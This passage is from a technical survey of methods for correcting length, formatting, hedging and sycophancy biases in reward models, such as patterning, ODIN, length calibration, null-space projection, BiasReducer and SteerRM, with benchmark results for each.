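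*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) tested a procedure based on RRM as a baseline for its own method. Fine-tuning five already trained reward models with this procedure raised their average accuracy on RM-Bench Hard from 52.5% to 56.7%. Training a reward model with the added pairs from the start might have a larger effect.

### New weights for existing pairs

Wang and colleagues applied a method called patterning to the Skywork data. It changes how much each existing pair counts, without adding new pairs, and then retrains the reward model.

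To choose the weights, the researchers first trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model in the usual way. They then sampled many slightly altered versions of its parameters that still fitted the training data well. Let $\phi$ be the loss on one part of RM-Bench, $\ell_j$ the loss on training pair $j$ and $L$ the average training loss. The effect of pair $j$, which the paper calls its susceptibility, is a covariance across the sampled versions:

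$$\chi_j(\phi)=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\;\ell_j-L\big]$$

If the versions that do better on pair $j$ also tend to do better on RM-Bench Hard, $\chi_j$ is negative for Hard, and giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

The developer then states which losses should change. The main target, $d\mu=(2,-1,-2)$, asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. Asking for worse results on Easy is reasonable because part of the accuracy there comes from style. Each pair receives the weight

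$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger}d\mu)_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change and $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities. It finds the smallest adjustment that should produce the requested changes, as long as those changes are small. A pair with a weight of 2 counts twice. If a weight is negative, the researchers swap the chosen and rejected answers and use the weight without its sign. This happened to 5.3% of the 74,508 pairs.

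A second version set separate targets for five categories of RM-Bench and swapped the labels of 18.1% of the pairs. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Gemma 2 9B reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, one target for all categories | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Patterning, separate targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

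By the rough calculation used earlier for RM-Bench, the first version reduces the effect of style from 0.67 to 0.23 and the effect of correctness from 0.48 to 0.40, in units of the spread of score differences. The second version reduces the effect of style only to about 0.43 but leaves the effect of correctness unchanged.

Results varied widely by category. In chat, the first version closed the gap between Easy accuracy (65.5%) and Hard accuracy (65.9%). In code, it changed almost nothing. On harmless requests that only sound alarming, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. Patterning had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, apparently because the preferred answers were longer, but the pairs also teach the model not to refuse harmless requests.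 Resetting their weights to 1 reversed about two thirds of the drop and preserved the improvement on Hard.

The weights do more than penalise length. Their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23, and a version that reweighted the pairs by length alone overcorrected, with higher accuracy on Hard than on Easy and a much larger loss on RewardBench 2. But the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, so part of the gain on Hard shows only that the method hit its target. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

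Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and every new target requires another full training run. Developers can reuse the weights within a model family. The weights computed on the nine-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the two-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter one. The gain was only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to a different family.

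### A separate output for length

ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward model's design. Two output layers, or heads, read the same internal state. During training their scores add up to the reward that has to fit the preference labels:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{quality}}(x,y)+r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

Additional loss terms train the length head's scores to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality head's scores not to. If the longer exercise answer scores two points higher, the length head might contribute 1.2 of those points and the quality head 0.8. The developer discards the length head after training, which reduces the difference to 0.8.

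The extra layer adds almost no computation to training, but the developer has to know in advance which feature to separate. The method has a larger problem when longer answers are better on average. In the earlier formula $r=q-b\,\ell$, $q$ is the score for content and $b$ is the deduction for length. The correlation between score and length is zero only if $b$ equals the correlation between content and length. If that correlation is 0.5, a quality head with no correlation to length must deduct half a point for each standard deviation of length, even from answers that need the space. This may explain why, in tests by Bu and colleagues on the WebGPT comparisons, ODIN made more than twice as many errors as an uncorrected model when people had chosen the longer answer.

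### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of an unbiased reward and a term that depends only on length. To estimate the second term, they collect scored answers and compute the average score at each length, $\hat r(|y|)$. The corrected difference between two answers is then

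$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\big[\hat r(|y_1|)-\hat r(|y_2|)\big]$$

If answers as long as the detailed exercise answer score 1.5 points more on average than answers as short as the concise one, subtracting that difference reduces the detailed answer's lead from two points to half a point.

The simplest version averages the scores of all answers whose length is within a fixed distance of the given answer's. A small distance leaves too few answers to average, while a large one blurs real changes in the bias. The preferred version uses locally weighted regression, which fits a line through the answers nearest in length, giving more weight to closer answers and less to outliers. The resulting curve can rise steeply for short answers and flatten or fall for long ones. ArmoRM's verbosity penalty, by contrast, deducts the same amount for each additional point of predicted verbosity.

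Across 33 reward models, the correction raised the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of 9.2. Deducting a fixed 0.001 points per character raised the average by 2.18. Strongly biased models gained most, as expected if the method removes a bias. The researchers also used corrected scores to label preference pairs for DPO, and the resulting policies had higher length-controlled win rates in all four combinations of policy and reward model.

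The method needs no labels and no access to the reward model's internals. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. The method needs so little because it assumes, as discussed earlier, that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. The curve also pools answers to different prompts, so if long answers mostly come from prompts with high scores, the correction penalises longer answers to every prompt.

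### Removing a direction from the internal state

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal state just before the output layer turns it into a score. For length, they record this state for verbose and for concise correct solutions to the same GSM8K problems. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $\mathbf p$:

$$\mathbf p=\frac{\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{verbose}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{concise}}}{\big\lVert\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{verbose}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{concise}}\big\rVert}$$

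Here $\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{verbose}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{concise}}$ are the average states for the two kinds of solution. When the model scores a new answer with state $\mathbf h$, the correction subtracts the part that lies along this direction. With several directions, which the researchers first make perpendicular to one another, the formula is

$$\mathbf h_{\text{null}}=\mathbf h-\sum_{k}\alpha\,(\mathbf p_k^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p_k$$

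At $\alpha=1$ nothing remains along $\mathbf p$, which is why the method is called null-space projection. For example, if the detailed exercise answer has a component of 2 along the length direction, the concise one has 0.5, and the output layer gives 0.4 points per unit, then length adds 0.6 points to the detailed answer's lead. The projection removes those points. If the output layer gives −0.4 points per unit, the projection removes a 0.6-point penalty instead. It can correct a bias in either direction, but it also removes any useful information that lies along $\mathbf p$.

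The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. In DeBERTa, the older model with a strong preference for length, it reduced the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067. In the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model, which penalises verbose solutions, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, as expected if the correction removed part of the penalty.

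Fein and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection from 64 candidates. On new GSM8K problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the average absolute correlation between score and length within a problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The correlation moved towards zero in all five models. On chat prompts from AlpacaEval, the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models. Projection did better than Huang and colleagues' calibration on both measures. However, Fein and colleagues computed a new direction from 293 AlpacaEval prompts for this test instead of reusing the one from mathematics, and they acknowledge that the choice of data matters for open-ended prompts.

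The method requires contrasting answers and access to the model's internal states, but no retraining. In a reward model with a linear output layer, projecting out one direction $\mathbf p$ gives the same scores as changing the output weights from $\mathbf w$ to $\mathbf w-\alpha(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf p)\,\mathbf p$. A developer can make this change once, and scoring an answer then takes no more computation than before.

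BiasReducer, the method that Liu and colleagues compared with RRM, edits the output weights with essentially this formula but chooses the directions differently. A small network learns to represent seven named attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, from measurements such as word counts and from controlled rewrites. The developers use held-out preference pairs to choose the strength of each edit, with a limit on how much accuracy may fall. For a new dataset, the program ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the scores and combines the edits for the highest-ranked ones. This ranking doesn't require preference labels, but it also doesn't show whether an attribute affects the scores for a good reason.

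BiasReducer raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 points on RM-Bench Hard, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict, which the researchers built from human votes where style conflicts with the preferred answer. Accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, about what guessing would achieve. On RM-Bench Hard and Arena-StyleConflict, style favors the worse answer, so any weakening of the preference for style raises accuracy. The main comparison doesn't include RM-Bench Easy, where patterning reduced accuracy.

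The researchers trained a Qwen3-4B policy and a Llama policy, each once with the original Mistral reward model and once with an edited version. The Qwen policy's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original and 285 after training with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the trained policy's answers at 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited version. For the Llama policy, the ratings were almost equal, at 4.02 and 4.01, but training with the edited version led to shorter answers with less unnecessary text.

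### Switching off features in the early layers

A single direction may mix formatting with other information. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore use sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to describe annotators' preferences, to split the internal state into many features. They compared 500 answers in Markdown with the same answers in plain text and selected the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the Markdown. During scoring, they set these features to zero and rebuilt the internal state from the rest. Most of the top-ranked candidate features were in the second to fourth of the model's 32 layers, and one responded to the asterisks that mark bold type.

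Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on Hard but fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The table shows the results for the first Skywork model and includes a simpler method that the researchers tried for comparison.

| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| SteerRM | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
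| Subtracting the average difference | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |

By the rough calculation, SteerRM reduces the effect of style from 0.64 to 0.41 and leaves the effect of correctness at 0.58. The simpler method makes the model strongly favour plain answers and almost unable to recognise correct ones.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a correction needs sparse features to work, but Fein and colleagues' results contradict this. The failure of the simpler method is weak evidence about projection because the two methods work differently. The simpler method subtracts the same vector from every answer, whether or not the answer contains Markdown, and does so at several layers, so later layers receive states unlike any in training. Projection removes only as much as each answer contains, and only after the last layer. Subtracting the same vector from every answer after the last layer would lower all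 scores equally and leave every comparison unchanged.

SteerRM needs no retraining, but it requires sparse autoencoders that have already been trained for the base model. Features selected for one reward model also don't always work well in another with the same base. Applying the features found in the Skywork model to Tulu, another Llama-based model, raised Tulu's Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered its Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and its overall average from 66.5% to 60.0%.

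### Which biases yield to a simple correction

The bias related to hedging has been reduced most clearly. After Fein and colleagues removed the direction that separates "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" from "The answer is", all five reward models generally preferred the direct version on questions they had ranked correctly and the hedged version on those they had ranked incorrectly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The correction also carried over to the benchmark's more varied answers. When the original and corrected models chose different answers, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected models' choices as expressing more uncertainty.

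The results for option order are less consistent. Projection significantly reduced the effect of a correct option's position in three of the five models.

Confidence ratings show how much the strength of a correction matters. For each correction strength, the table gives the correlation between the confidence rating a reward model favoured (low, medium or high) and whether the model had identified the correct answer. A strength of zero means no correction.

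| Reward model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 0.6B) | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Ai2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full projection more than doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen-based model but cut it by more than half for both Llama-based models. For those two, the removed directions probably also carried information about whether the answer was right. A strength of 1.5 reverses the sign of the original component along a direction and halves its size. A developer using this correction therefore needs questions with known answers to find the right strength for each reward model.

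Every method tested on the length and formatting biases partly reduced them, but accuracy can fall when the longer or more elaborate answer is better, as the results on RM-Bench Easy, WebGPT and harmless requests show.

Projection could not remove harmful agreement with the user without weakening helpful agreement or causing other problems. The agreement rates given earlier showed that a user's suggestion does more than add a fixed bonus, which projection could have removed. Fein and colleagues believe that the signal for agreement overlaps with signals the model needs to judge the answer. They also class sensitivity to a particular model's style as resistant to projection, because style is hard to separate from content and may depend on the prompt.

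BiasReducer's results on sycophancy look more favourable. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the Llama policy's sycophancy at 0.11 after training on the original reward and 0.03 after training on the edited one. For the Qwen policy, the rating fell from 0.08 to 0.04. These ratings don't measure whether the policies also became less willing to agree with users who were right, which is where projection failed.
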